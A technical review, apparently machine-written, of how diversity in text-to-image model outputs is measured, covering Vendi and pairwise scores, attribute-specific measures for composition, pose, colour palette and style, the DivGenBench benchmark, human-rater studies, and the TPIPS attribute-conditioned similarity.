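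Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, found both effects on ImageNet with DINOv2. At bandwidths of 20 and 30, the score counted redundant images as separate kinds. At a bandwidth of 60, it was almost the same for 100 images as for 1,000. With the cosine kernel, which has no bandwidth, the score stayed relatively constant when they increased a generator's diversity in small steps. They recommend choosing a bandwidth that separates the groups in the data, but this leaves room for judgment, and their own main ImageNet experiment used 30, one of the values that they say inflates the count.

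A bandwidth that suits one embedding can be useless for another. Ospanov and Farnia used about 30 to 40 for DINOv2, 5 for CLIP and 1 for a network called SwAV. The bandwidths differ because the embeddings differ in length and spread. If a team scaled its DINOv2 embeddings to length 1 but kept σ = 30, even ten embeddings at right angles to one another would score only about 1.01. Teams therefore have to report the scaling along with the bandwidth.

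### Optimising the same images for different measures

All these studies score images that already exist. Harrington and colleagues instead used diversity measures as targets, which shows what kinds of change each measure rewards. They adjusted the starting noise of each set of four images step by step to minimise

L = −(λ_q/B) Σ r(xᵢ, c) − λ_div·v + (λ_reg/B) Σ reg(zᵢ).

Here B = 4 is the number of images, r is the reward for image i's quality or its match to the prompt c, v is the diversity of the set, and the last term keeps each noise array zᵢ at a length typical of Gaussian noise. The λs set the weight of each term.

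Harrington and colleagues compared seven choices of v on SDXL-Turbo, using 553 prompts from the GenEval benchmark, many as simple as "a photo of a bench". Five were distances between images: the DINOv2 patch distance, DreamSim, LPIPS, the distance between colour histograms, and the distance between images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The other two, the Vendi score and the DPP score, evaluate the set as a whole, using cosine similarities between DINOv2 class tokens. The DPP score is log det(I + K), where K is the similarity matrix and I is the identity matrix. Harrington and colleagues give its range for four images as 0 to 2.77, but four identical images score log 5, or 1.61.

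Each row of the table is one choice of target, and bold marks the score that the optimisation aimed at.

| Target | DINOv2 patches | DreamSim | LPIPS | Colour histogram | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary noise) | 0.588 | 0.249 | 0.643 | 0.094 | 2.00 |
| DINOv2 patches | **0.892** | 0.476 | 0.799 | 0.165 | 3.65 |
| DreamSim | 0.718 | **0.763** | 0.786 | 0.177 | 2.92 |
| LPIPS | 0.680 | 0.383 | **0.852** | 0.146 | 2.28 |
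| Colour histogram | 0.661 | 0.401 | 0.726 | **0.376** | 2.33 |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 0.684 | 0.362 | 0.768 | 0.145 | 2.32 |
| DPP | 0.787 | 0.477 | 0.778 | 0.170 | 4.00 |
| Vendi | 0.791 | 0.486 | 0.782 | 0.167 | **4.00** |

Optimising any one measure raised all the others, but unevenly. Optimising the Vendi score achieved two thirds of the rise in LPIPS that came from optimising LPIPS directly, whereas optimising LPIPS achieved only 14% of the possible rise in the Vendi score. Other targets helped least with the colour-histogram distance, which quadrupled when it was the target but less than doubled otherwise.

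The pictures changed in ways that the scores alone would not reveal. With DINOv2 patches as the target, Harrington and colleagues saw more variety in colour, lighting and pose. With DPP, they saw it in the objects' shapes, colours and poses and in the backgrounds. Three of the other targets had characteristic failures:

- **DreamSim** sometimes produced a blurred image. Blurring one picture of a bench moves it away from the other three without making the set more varied in any useful sense. This target also caused the largest drop in HPSv2, an automatic score for how much people would like an image (from 0.263 to 0.243).
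- **The colour histogram** tended to produce plain backgrounds, because large areas of different solid colours are an efficient way to separate histograms.
- **LPIPS** did not restore missing content. If the first image for "a photo of a surfboard" contained no surfboard, the optimised one still had none. Harrington and colleagues think that more weight on matching the prompt could fix this.

These failures also support the argument about embeddings. A score rises with any difference that its embedding keeps, even if no one would call that difference diversity.

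A change in the starting noise usually alters several attributes at once. If the noise that gives a dog a darker coat also gives it a new pose and background, the colour target will raise the DINOv2 and LPIPS scores even if those measures are insensitive to colour. The carry-over may therefore come as much from how the generator links attributes as from overlap between the measures, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice of measure hardly matters. A tuned model could lose variety in one attribute but not the others, and the measures would then diverge.

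The sizes of the gains are not strictly comparable either. The limit was 50 steps for DreamSim, 60 for LPIPS, colour and small pixels, and 100 for the other three. Runs could also stop early if they reached a preset level of diversity. For DPP and Vendi, that threshold was four times the starting score, which is above the maximum for DPP and effectively out of reach for Vendi. Those runs therefore used all their steps, which may explain part of their success.

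Harrington and colleagues also asked people which of two grids of four images had more variety, using 80 prompts that each named a single object. People chose the sets optimised for DPP or Vendi over those optimised for DINOv2 patch distance. Harrington and colleagues explain this by saying that making one image very different raises an average over pairs but cannot raise a set-level score. This is too strong, because if three images stay identical and the fourth becomes unrelated, the Vendi score still rises from 1 to 1.75. That is a quarter of the way to its maximum of 4, while the mean distance rises to half of its maximum. The comparison also changed the embedding, from patches to class tokens, as well as the formula. People may have chosen the Vendi sets because whole-image embeddings reward changes of subject and setting, rather than because of the Vendi formula. Running the same test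 with a mean distance between class tokens would separate the two explanations. Albuquerque and colleagues directly tested how well different embeddings match human ratings.

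## Detecting collapse of composition, pose, colour palette and style

Each of the four sets of dancer pictures lacks variety in one attribute and keeps it in the other three, so a general score should fall only partway to its minimum. Suppose each pair in a set of ten fully varied pictures has a similarity of 0.5, and composition accounts for a tenth of each distance. If a model gives every picture the same composition, every similarity rises to 0.55, the mean distance falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and the Vendi score falls from 5.3 to 4.8. A fall of about 10% is easy to miss, and it does not show which attribute lost variety.

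Direct measures avoid this problem by extracting one attribute from each picture, such as the dancer's position or limb angles, and comparing only that. Another approach is to name the attribute in words, as in the measures Albuquerque and colleagues tested. Nobody seems to have scored sets exactly like these four, so predictions about them must be based on measurements of similar changes or on reasoning from how each score works.

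### Composition

In the fixed-composition set, the dancer is always in the centre and about the same size. LPIPS should fall clearly, because it compares images position by position and the central positions nearly always show a dancer. This is an inference from the formula, but the experiments with small shifts support it.

The DreamSim score should fall less, since the mirroring test suggests that it may be almost insensitive to left-right variation. Vendi scores on DINOv2 class tokens and on CLIP embeddings should also fall only slightly, given how those networks were trained.

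A comparison of real models suggests that diversity scores can fall only modestly when a model repeats poses and compositions. In *Composing People Together*, Peng, Hariharan and Averbuch-Elor (2026) generated five images per prompt of people interacting, and found that FLUX tended to repeat a narrow range of poses, viewpoints and arrangements. On the shortest prompts, its mean distance between DINOv2 features was 16% lower than that of the older SDXL (0.52 against 0.62), but its LPIPS was only 6% lower (0.60 against 0.64). Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had the same LPIPS as SDXL but a lower DINOv2 distance, 0.55. These models differ in much more than composition, so the figures don't isolate its effect. Peng and colleagues also warn that some methods scored high because repeated editing left visible flaws in the images.

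A program can measure composition directly by running an object detector, which draws a box around the dancer, and recording the box's centre and size as fractions of the frame. The score is the spread of these numbers over the seeds. *Why Settle for Mid* (2025) applied this idea to layouts that a language model had proposed for prompts such as "an object to the right of another", and found that the centres and sizes of the boxes often clustered together.

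Like the mean pairwise distance, the standard deviation can be nearly the same for two repeated positions as for ten different ones. If the dancer's centre is a quarter of the way across the frame in five images and three quarters of the way across in the other five, the standard deviation is 0.25. Ten evenly spaced positions between 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.26, so it is worth plotting the positions as well.

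*Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) compares whole layouts instead. It reduces each picture to two 24 × 24 grids. One is a grey thumbnail, and in the other each cell holds the share of its area inside a detected object's box. The layout similarity of two pictures is the correlation between their grids. As a baseline, the paper also correlates pictures of different kinds of object made from the same seed and requested number of objects, which helps because a raw correlation is hard to interpret by itself.

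The two grids can disagree on the fixed-composition set. A spotlit dancer on a dark stage and a black woodcut figure on white paper may have the same outline, but their thumbnails have opposite patterns of light and dark, so the correlation could be negative. The box grid avoids this error if the detector finds both figures. But detectors may miss figures in unusual styles, and a box does not record the viewpoint, so a dancer seen from the balcony can fill the same box as one seen from the front row.

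### Pose

In the fixed-pose set, the dancer appears in different parts of the frame, so the repeated limbs rarely line up and LPIPS should fall only slightly. A Vendi score on DINOv2 may fall more, since DINOv2's training does not make its features insensitive to pose. With CLIP, the size of the drop probably depends on whether the lost poses have common names. These predictions are all inferences.

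There is indirect evidence that pose diversity and the DreamSim score can move in opposite directions. *CoDi* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested SDXL-based methods for drawing the same character in several scenes. The table gives a direct measure of pose diversity and the mean distances between pictures of one character. The CLIP and DINOv2 distances are converted from the reported similarities.

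| Method | CLIP | DINOv2 | DreamSim | Pose diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SDXL | 0.158 | 0.199 | 0.314 | 0.0772 |
| ConsiStory | 0.125 | 0.157 | 0.234 | 0.0621 |
| CoDi | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.214 | 0.0758 |

CoDi's images are closer together than ConsiStory's under all three embeddings, but their poses are 22% more varied. Compared with ordinary SDXL, CoDi lowers the DreamSim distance by 32% and pose diversity by only 2%. Most of the drop in DreamSim distance must therefore come from the character's more consistent appearance rather than from a loss of pose diversity. The prompts within each set described different scenes, so these are not within-prompt scores, but a drop in DreamSim distance could also be mistaken for a loss of pose diversity when all the images come from a single prompt.

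Gao and colleagues computed pose diversity in three steps.

1. A pose-estimation network, ViTPose, finds the coordinates of the body's joints in each picture. These are called keypoints.
2. For each pair of pictures, Procrustes analysis shifts, turns and resizes the skeletons so that they match as closely as possible.
3. The program averages the distance between corresponding keypoints, and then averages over the pairs.

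The alignment removes differences in position and size that belong to composition. It also removes some differences that people would count as pose. For example, a dancer standing with arms outstretched and a dancer lying on the floor in the same shape would have a distance of about 0.

*CURVTON-205K* (2026), a collection of images for virtual clothes fitting, uses joint angles instead. From 17 keypoints it calculates the angle at eight joints, computes the variance of each angle over the images, and averages the eight variances. If K_b is the joint and K_a and K_c are the points on either side, the angle is

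θ = arccos[(K_a − K_b) · (K_c − K_b) / (‖K_a − K_b‖ ‖K_c − K_b‖)].

With the shoulder at (0, 2), the elbow at (0, 0) and the wrist at (2, 0), the dot product is 0 and the elbow angle is 90 degrees. Moving the wrist to (0, −2) straightens the arm to 180 degrees. If a dancer's elbow is at 90 degrees in five images and 180 degrees in the other five, the angle has a variance of 45² = 2,025 square degrees. If the other seven joint angles don't change, the score is 2,025/8, or about 253. The skeletons don't need to be aligned, because shifting, turning or resizing a skeleton leaves its angles unchanged.

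Both methods have a serious problem because they work on flat images of a three-dimensional body. An outstretched arm can look long from the front and short from the side, and a bent knee can look straight from some angles. On the fixed-pose set, where the viewpoint varies, neither score would be 0. A model could therefore lose all its variety of poses and still appear to have some because the viewpoint changes. It could also appear to lose poses when it has only stopped varying the viewpoint. Estimating the pose in three dimensions would help, but the estimate would add errors of its own.

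Hidden limbs, long skirts and unusual drawing styles can also lead to false keypoints. If the network misplaces the elbow differently in each woodcut, the errors raise the diversity score. A program can discard low-confidence keypoints, but the result may then depend on the threshold. Gao and colleagues tried several thresholds, and CoDi outperformed the other consistent-character methods at all of them.

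### Colour palette

All ten pictures in the fixed-palette set are deep red and black with a little gold. The DreamSim score should fall moderately, because removing colour changed some of its choices in tests. The LPIPS score should fall too, but probably not by much, because LPIPS responds weakly to colour noise. Vendi scores on DINOv2 and CLIP should fall little, though both predictions are inferences. DINOv2 was trained to produce similar features when colours are altered, and CLIP probably responds mainly to colours that captions name.

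Palette and pose can vary separately, as selecting images with different distance measures shows. In *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation*, Parmar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) generated a pool of candidates for each prompt and chose a small group that best combined individual quality with pairwise distance. Four images generated in the ordinary way for "a giant neon rose" were all red and had similar poses. Using a colour-based distance gave a group that included blue, orange and pink roses, while using a distance based on DINOv2 features gave roses with different poses and camera angles.

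For the prompt "A photo of a Ferrari", every candidate image from FLUX.1 schnell was red, so the selected cars varied in pose but not in colour. The main method in that work selects images by the distance between their DINOv2 patch features. A set can therefore gain DINOv2 distance while its dominant colour stays fixed.

A colour histogram measures palette directly, as the share of the picture that falls in each of several colour bins. One common distance between histograms p and q is

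d(p, q) = 1 − Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ), summed over the bins.

Take five bins and three pictures of the dancer.

| Picture | Red | Black | Gold | Blue | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 40% | 0% | 35% | 25% |

Pictures 1 and 2 share 45% red, 40% black and 10% gold, so their distance is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Pictures 1 and 3 share only 40% black, so their distance is 0.60. The distance between pictures 2 and 3 is also 0.60.

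Suppose a base model makes five pictures with the warm palette and five with the cold one. Pictures with the same palette are 0.05 apart, and pictures with different palettes are 0.60 apart. There are 20 pairs with the same palette and 25 with different palettes, so the mean distance is (25 × 0.60 + 20 × 0.05)/45 = 0.36. If a tuned model uses only the warm palette, the mean falls by 86% to 0.05, a far larger drop than any general score is likely to show.

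Binning can produce a large distance from a colour change that hardly anyone would notice. Suppose red fills half of each picture. If the red in one is slightly darker and falls in the next bin, half the picture no longer matches and the distance is 0.5, the same as if the red were replaced with blue. The earth mover's distance is better because it takes into account how far apart the colours are. It treats one histogram as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn it into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it is moved.

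Colour distances should be measured in a space such as CIELAB, where they roughly match the differences people see. CIELAB describes a colour by its lightness and its positions from green to red and from blue to yellow. Suppose the first red is at (35, 55, 35), the darker red at (30, 50, 30) and the blue at (35, 10, −50). The two reds are √(5² + 5² + 5²) = 8.7 apart, and the first red and the blue are √(45² + 85²) = 96.2 apart. Only half of the picture has to change colour, so the earth mover's distance is half of each value, or 4.3 for the darker red and 48.1 for the blue.

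Colour histograms don't record where colours appear in an image, so a red dancer on a black stage can have the same histogram as a black dancer on a red stage if the areas match. Large backgrounds also dominate the comparison. If the costume fills 5% of the frame, changing it from red to blue adds at most 0.05 to the first distance, although a person may notice that change first. Separate histograms for the dancer and the background would reveal such changes, but they require separating the two correctly.

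### Style

The fixed-style set consists of glossy colour photographs. General scores should detect this collapse fairly well, since replacing a photograph with a woodcut changes texture, outlines and usually colour across the whole frame. LPIPS should therefore fall when style collapses, though this is inferred from its formula. *ArtNVG* (2024) similarly warns that style may affect LPIPS even when it is used to compare content.

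*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested how well CLIP and DINO match pictures by style, using each network to find the closest match to a query picture in a large database. One test used clip art, infographics, paintings, photographs and sketches, and the queries showed different kinds of subject from the pictures in the database. The closest match was the same type of picture as the query 74.0% of the time with CLIP and 72.2% with DINO, against 20% by chance. The embeddings therefore retain broad differences of style even when the subject changes. In a harder test with paintings by 1,119 artists, CLIP found a work by the same artist 59.4% of the time and DINO 46.9%, though some of these matches may be due to artists painting the same subjects repeatedly.

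These tests used DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, so they are less direct evidence for a DINOv2 Vendi score. DreamSim should also register style, because it builds on CLIP and DINO. But on W1KP, the scale based on DreamSim, pairs that share only style are just one level above pairs that share very little, so losing variety in style alone may change the score only slightly.

Somepalli and colleagues also trained a network for style, the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD). They started from CLIP and used 511,921 pictures with 3,840 tags for artists, media and movements. Training brought together the embeddings of pictures that shared a tag, and those of flipped, resized or rotated copies of the same picture. They did not use blurred or recoloured copies, because those changes alter style. In the tests above, CSD found the right form 78.3% of the time and the right artist 64.6%. The mean pairwise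 cosine distance between CSD embeddings gives a score for diversity of style.

CSD does not separate style from palette. Somepalli and colleagues define style to include colour, composition and perspective, so the score may fall on the fixed-palette set and stay well above 0 on the fixed-style set. CSD may also be weak at telling one kind of photograph from another, because they removed very common tags such as "photograph" from the training data on the grounds that these did not suggest a distinct style. A shift from varied photographs to uniformly glossy ones could therefore change the score less than a shift between two schools of painting.

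CSD's scale is also uneven. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (Frochte, 2026) computed CSD similarities among 1,799 works by 91 artists. For 23 of the artists, their own works were typically less similar to each other than to the works of some other artist. Pairs of Delacroix paintings had a median similarity of 0.372, while pairs of one Delacroix and one Goya had a median of 0.455. When the works were resampled, this pattern remained clear for only two of the 23 artists, so many of these cases are close. Similar problems occurred with CLIP and DINOv2 for artists from the same tradition.

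The median similarity between an artist's own works was 0.780 for Goya and 0.149 for Vrubel, which correspond to distances of 0.22 and 0.85. If generated pictures behaved the same way, a model that always imitated Vrubel would appear almost four times as diverse as one that always imitated Goya. Tuning could then lower the CSD score just by moving the pictures into a more compact region of the embedding space. Frochte recommends a correction called CSLS, which lowers the similarity of pictures that lie close to many others. When each work was compared with an artist's whole collection, CSLS reduced the number of artists with the wrong order from 15 to 4.

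### Attributes against scores

The table shows how far each score should fall when a set loses variety in only one attribute. "Measured" means that someone has tested the score, or a network behind it, on a similar change. "Partly measured" means that the tests covered only part of the change or used a closely related network.

| Attribute lost | Pairwise LPIPS | Pairwise DreamSim | Vendi on DINOv2 class tokens | Vendi on CLIP |
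|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Clear fall; partly measured | Small fall; partly measured | Small fall; reasoned | Small fall; reasoned |
| Pose | Small fall; reasoned | Small fall; partly measured | Moderate fall; reasoned | Small fall; reasoned |
| Colour palette | Small fall; partly measured | Moderate fall; measured | Small fall; reasoned | Small fall; reasoned |
| Style | Moderate fall; reasoned | Moderate fall; partly measured | Moderate fall; partly measured | Clear fall; measured |

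The entries describe sets in which the other three attributes vary freely. A fixed pose would lower LPIPS much more if the dancer also stood in the same place in every picture.

### DivGenBench

The DivGenBench benchmark (Chen and colleagues, December 2025) measures several attributes separately in reward-tuned models. It has 3,200 prompts, with 800 each for identity, style, layout and tone. The identity prompts specify people of particular ages, sexes, ethnicities and features. Each style prompt specifies one of 27 art styles, and the tone prompts specify properties such as dim light or muted colours. The layout prompts specify an object and a number, as in "three boats", but not the arrangement.

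**Identity similarity** is the average cosine similarity between the ArcFace embeddings of all pairs of generated faces. A higher value means the faces are more alike.

**Style coverage** uses CSD to match each generated picture to the closest painting in a training collection. It counts how many different paintings are matched and estimates how many an unlimited number of generated pictures would match. The score is this estimate divided by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. A score of 0.179 means that the generated pictures cover 17.9% as much of the collection as real paintings do.

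**Spatial dispersion** compares where objects appear in pictures from the same prompt. A detector draws a box around each object, and the program pairs the boxes in two pictures to maximise their total overlap. The overlap of two boxes is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. For each pair of pictures, the program divides the total overlap by the number of boxes in the picture that has more. The score is 1 minus the average of these values over all pairs.

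**Photographic variance** uses three numbers for each picture: its average saturation, its average brightness and its contrast, which is the standard deviation of its grey values. The score is the sum of the standard deviations of these numbers over all pictures. It ignores hue, so it cannot replace a measure of palette. A red picture and a blue one count as identical if they have the same saturation, brightness and contrast.

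Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1 dev with the existing reward-tuning methods Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and SRPO, and with their own method, D²-Align, which corrects the reward for some of its biases. The reward came from HPS-v2.1, a model trained on human preferences. For one row of the table, they combined it with a CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Model | Style coverage | Spatial dispersion | Photographic variance | Identity similarity |
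|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.280 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.391 |
| Flow-GRPO with CLIP added | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 | 0.276 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.348 |
| SRPO | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.259 |
| D²-Align | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.251 |

After Flow-GRPO training on HPS-v2.1 alone, style coverage fell by 75%, photographic variance by 59% and spatial dispersion by 31%, while faces became more alike. When 20 human evaluators chose the model that best showed the requested variety and avoided repetition, they picked the untuned model for tone 26.7% of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time. Separate scores are useful because opposite changes could offset each other in a single number. With SRPO, for example, style coverage rose by 31% while photographic variance fell by 14%.

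Spatial dispersion, the only within-prompt score of the four, fell by 31% because the average overlap between layouts rose from 0.437 to 0.611. But overlap depends on the size of the objects as well as their positions. If an object 60% as wide as the frame moves sideways by a fifth of the frame, its old and new boxes have an overlap of 0.5, while for an object 20% as wide as the frame the overlap is 0. A model that started drawing larger objects would therefore lose spatial dispersion even if it moved them just as much. Wrong object counts can raise spatial dispersion. If one picture has three sandwiches and another has two of them in the same places, the overlap is only 2/3. Chen and colleagues show reward-tuned models getting such counts wrong, so the true loss of layout diversity could be larger or smaller than 31%.

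The prompts for identity, style and tone explicitly specify different things, so those three scores can fall because the tuned model doesn't follow the prompts, even if its pictures for any one prompt vary as much as before. Suppose half the prompts specify a dim picture and half a bright one. A base model's pictures have a brightness of about 0.2 for the dim prompts and 0.8 for the bright ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each prompt, so the standard deviation over all pictures is about 0.30. If the tuned model makes every picture bright, with the same variation within each prompt, the standard deviation over all pictures falls to 0.05.

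The Flow-GRPO results partly fit this explanation. Training on HPS-v2.1 alone lowered the CLIP score from 0.315 to 0.283, meaning the pictures matched their prompts less well. Adding CLIP to the reward raised the score to 0.317 and recovered much of the lost variety in style and tone.

The pooled scores still set an upper limit on variation within a prompt. The total variance of brightness equals the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' averages, and the same holds for saturation and contrast. The average within-prompt variation, expressed as the same sum of three standard deviations, is therefore at most 0.168 in the Flow-GRPO model. In the untuned model it could have been as high as 0.408, so tuning is certain to have reduced it only if it started above 0.168. For identity, the limit is too loose to be useful. The mean cosine distance between faces fell from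 0.720 to 0.609, but faces from one prompt could be far more alike than that both before and after tuning.

A good result on prompts that name different attributes does not rule out collapse on a single prompt. *DIMCIM* (2025) found that LDM2.1, an earlier diffusion model, drew refrigerators in different colours when the prompts named the colours, but the refrigerators showed little variety when the prompt left the colour open.

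## Agreement with human judgments and scores for a named attribute

Keypoints, colour histograms and style embeddings each measure one attribute, and each required a separate tool. Asking about an attribute in words is more flexible. For example, a person can look at ten pictures of a dancer and judge how much the costume or stage lighting varies. Several teams have used such questions to check general diversity scores against human judgment or to build scores that take the attribute's name as an input.

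### Raters need to know what should vary

In a study of November 2025, Albuquerque and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, began with control sets for which they had decided the right answers in advance. They chose ten pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as flowers and colour or animals and background. For flowers and colour, Imagen 3 generated images for three sets of eight:

- eight roses, each in a different colour;
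- eight kinds of flower, all red;
- eight kinds of flower, each in a different colour.

Raters compared two sets side by side and chose the left one, the right one, "equally diverse" or "unable to answer". Because the attribute was colour, the all-red set should lose to either multicoloured set, and the two multicoloured sets should tie. One sentence in the paper puts the all-red set in the tie, but this contradicts the paper's previous sentence and is presumably a slip.

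When the question named no attribute, raters gave the intended answer 30.0% of the time for sets of four images and 26.7% for sets of eight, no better than guessing among the three real answers. When the question named the attribute, the figures rose to 82.5% and 53.3%. Eight images are harder to keep track of than four, so Albuquerque and colleagues also had raters count the attribute's values in each set before comparing them. Counting raised the figure for eight images to 77.9%.

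Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that an evaluation of diversity has to specify the attribute, but the control sets support a narrower claim. A rater who compares eight colours of rose with eight kinds of red flower can't know that only colour counts, so "equally diverse" is a sensible answer even though it is scored as wrong. The low figures show that people don't guess the intended attribute, but they may still be able to judge overall variety.

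The answer key was also imperfect, because it was based on the prompts rather than the pictures. One set of chair images was supposed to show eight materials, but every rater counted only three or four. The prompts had asked for metals such as iron and aluminium, which looked much the same.

### How often the Vendi score agrees with raters

The main study used 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as apple and colour or chair and style. A language model proposed the pairs and was instructed to leave out people, so the results don't cover human pose. Raters compared sets of eight images from five models: Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5, Muse 2.2, DALL-E 3 and Flux 1.1. They always knew the attribute and counted its values before comparing the sets. Five of the 20 raters judged each comparison, and the study collected 24,591 annotations, including the pilot runs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is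 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was above 0.8 throughout.

Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest for diversity, and neither was significantly less diverse than any other model. Imagen 3 was more diverse than Imagen 2.5, but both had the same automatic prompt-following score (0.959), so Imagen 3's extra variety did not come from ignoring the prompt.

Albuquerque and colleagues then computed Vendi scores for the same sets. They left out ties and found that the set raters judged more diverse had the higher Vendi score about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to about 80% when the raters' counts, which run from 1 to 8, differed by more than four. These cases made up about 24% of the data, so agreement on the remaining comparisons must have been only about 60%.

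Surprisingly, no embedding was significantly better than another overall. Inception, DINOv2 and ViT (a transformer trained to classify photographs) used only the images, while CLIP and PALI also used text. The image-only networks did best where the counts were far apart.

The order was different on the control sets, where ViT did best, followed by a method without embeddings that had PALI give a one-word answer for each image and counted the distinct answers. Inception did poorly. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that when real models lacked variety, they usually produced nearly identical pictures, which Inception detects easily. In the control sets, one thing changes while another stays fixed, such as the background behind an animal. The four sets of dancer pictures are like this too, so good agreement on real models' output doesn't show that a score would detect the loss of a single attribute.

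None of the embeddings was much use for recognising ties. When raters judge one comparison to be a tie and another not to be, the gap between Vendi scores should be smaller for the tie. With every embedding, it was smaller less than 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some disagreement would remain even with a perfect embedding, because raters counted values while the Vendi score also depends on how often each value occurs. Suppose an embedding captures only colour, with similarity 1 for the same colour and 0 for different ones. Eight flowers in four colours, split 5, 1, 1 and 1, have a Vendi score of 2.93. Eight flowers in three colours, split 3, 3 and 2, have a score of 2.95. A rater counting colours would judge the first set more diverse, although its Vendi score is very slightly lower.

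The Vendi score did better at ranking whole models. With Inception or PALI embeddings, it reversed none of the significant human results, though it found some differences that the raters did not. Errors on single comparisons can cancel out over 86 concepts if they don't all favour the same model. Another model significantly beat Imagen 3 only when the score used ViT, the best embedding on the control sets.

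### Why adding text gave no clear gain

Albuquerque and colleagues tested whether naming the attribute, which helped people so much, also helps an embedding. They paired each image with one of four questions. For apples and colour, these would be "What is the color of the apple?", "What is the color?", "What is the apple?" and "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" The two questions about the attribute gave no consistent advantage over the others, including the one about the Eiffel Tower. Albuquerque and colleagues infer that the embeddings depend mostly on the image and that the networks largely ignore the text.

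Including an attribute's name as text may not change how a diversity score ranks sets of images. Suppose a program appends the same unit-length text embedding to every unit-length image embedding. If two images have cosine similarity s, their joined embeddings have similarity (1 + s)/2. This halves every cosine distance, whatever the text is, so ranking sets by mean distance gives the same order as before. For the attribute's name to matter, the network has to use it to select which image features to keep, and it is unlikely to learn this unless its training rewards it.

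### TPIPS, a similarity for a named attribute

Wang, Nitzan and colleagues provided such training in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (July 2026). Their measure, Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity (TPIPS), takes two images and any short phrase naming an attribute, and returns the images' similarity in that attribute.

They trained it on a task in which people pick the odd one out of three images. A language model wrote three versions of each prompt that differed in five to seven attributes, so that no single image was the odd one out for every attribute. For a prompt about a golden retriever in a park, for example, one image might have the unusual pose, another the unusual lighting and the third the unusual trees. FLUX.1 dev generated all three images from the same seed. For each attribute, five people then chose the image that differed most, or answered "can't tell". The dataset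 has 24,342 triplets and just over a million votes.

Wang and colleagues trained TPIPS on sets of three images generated from different prompts with the same seed, because images from a single prompt often vary too little. In a within-prompt set, the images instead share a prompt and have different seeds.

The training converts similarities into a prediction of the votes. If images 2 and 3 are the most alike, image 1 is probably the odd one out, so the similarity of each pair counts as evidence for the remaining image. With s₂₃ as the similarity of images 2 and 3 for the named attribute, the predicted probability that a person picks image 1 is

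p₁ = exp(s₂₃/τ) / [exp(s₂₃/τ) + exp(s₁₃/τ) + exp(s₁₂/τ)],

where the temperature τ sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the prediction. The formulas for p₂ and p₃ have the same form. If yₖ is the share of people who chose image k, the loss is

L = −Σ yₖ log pₖ.

Suppose the attribute is the dancer's pose, the similarities are s₂₃ = 0.9, s₁₃ = 0.4 and s₁₂ = 0.3, and τ = 0.2. The predictions are then 0.88, 0.07 and 0.04. If four people chose image 1 and one chose image 2, the loss is 0.62. The lowest possible loss for these votes is 0.50, reached when the predictions equal the vote shares.

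Adding the same amount to all three similarities does not change the predictions. As with DreamSim, the loss therefore depends on the differences between similarities and does not determine their overall level.

Wang and colleagues built several versions by tuning Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a vision-language model. One version processes one image at a time, along with the attribute's name, and compares the embeddings. Another processes both images together. The table shows how often a randomly chosen rater agreed with a measure's choice of odd one out. The first column covers all the questions, and the second covers only the roughly one-tenth that asked which image looked most different overall.

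| Measure | All questions | Overall similarity only |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 46.2% | 53.9% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding before tuning | 58.3% | 60.1% |
| TPIPS, images processed separately | 64.1% | 66.5% |

Guessing would give 33.3%. The version of TPIPS that processes both images together reached 64.7% across all questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rated each pair from 0 to 10, reached 58.4%.

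LPIPS and DreamSim don't take the attribute into account, so they were unlikely to score well in the first column, where the triplets were designed so that the right choice changes with the attribute. In the second column, which has no named attribute, DreamSim scores within 1.4 points of TPIPS.

For comparison, two votes drawn at random for the same question matched 67.5% of the time. A measure can exceed this figure by picking the image most people chose. If four people choose one image and one chooses another, two random votes match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a measure that picks the majority's image scores 0.80. TPIPS is close to the agreement between two individuals, but it could still improve.

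A separate test used the outputs of 17 image-editing and 3D algorithms. Raters chose which of two pictures was closer to a reference in a named attribute. TPIPS matched their choices 79.3% of the time and DreamSim 72.9%. Agreement between people was 10 points higher than TPIPS's.

TPIPS also cannot fully separate an attribute from the identity of the objects. Wang and colleagues used it to compare pictures by the number of objects, with a picture of two ducks as the reference. Other pictures of two ducks received higher similarities than pictures of two other objects, though a picture with a different number of ducks received a much lower one. If TPIPS handles pose in the same way, ten different dancers in one pose would appear to have some variety of pose, and a model could collapse to a single pose without the score reaching its minimum.

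### T-DIG puts TPIPS into the Vendi score

*T-DIG*, published in October 2026, describes a system in which users write what they would like to vary in a set of images. A language model then writes a different version of the prompt for each image. To measure the result, the system computes a TPIPS embedding of each image for the requested attribute, calculates a Vendi score from the cosine similarities, and rescales it:

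D = (VS − 1) / (K − 1),

where VS is the Vendi score and K is the number of images. D is 0 if all the embeddings are identical and 1 if they are all at right angles. Four images with a Vendi score of 2 have D = 0.33.

This needs the version of TPIPS that processes images separately. When a network processes two images together, its representation of one can depend on the other, so the similarities may not form a valid kernel.

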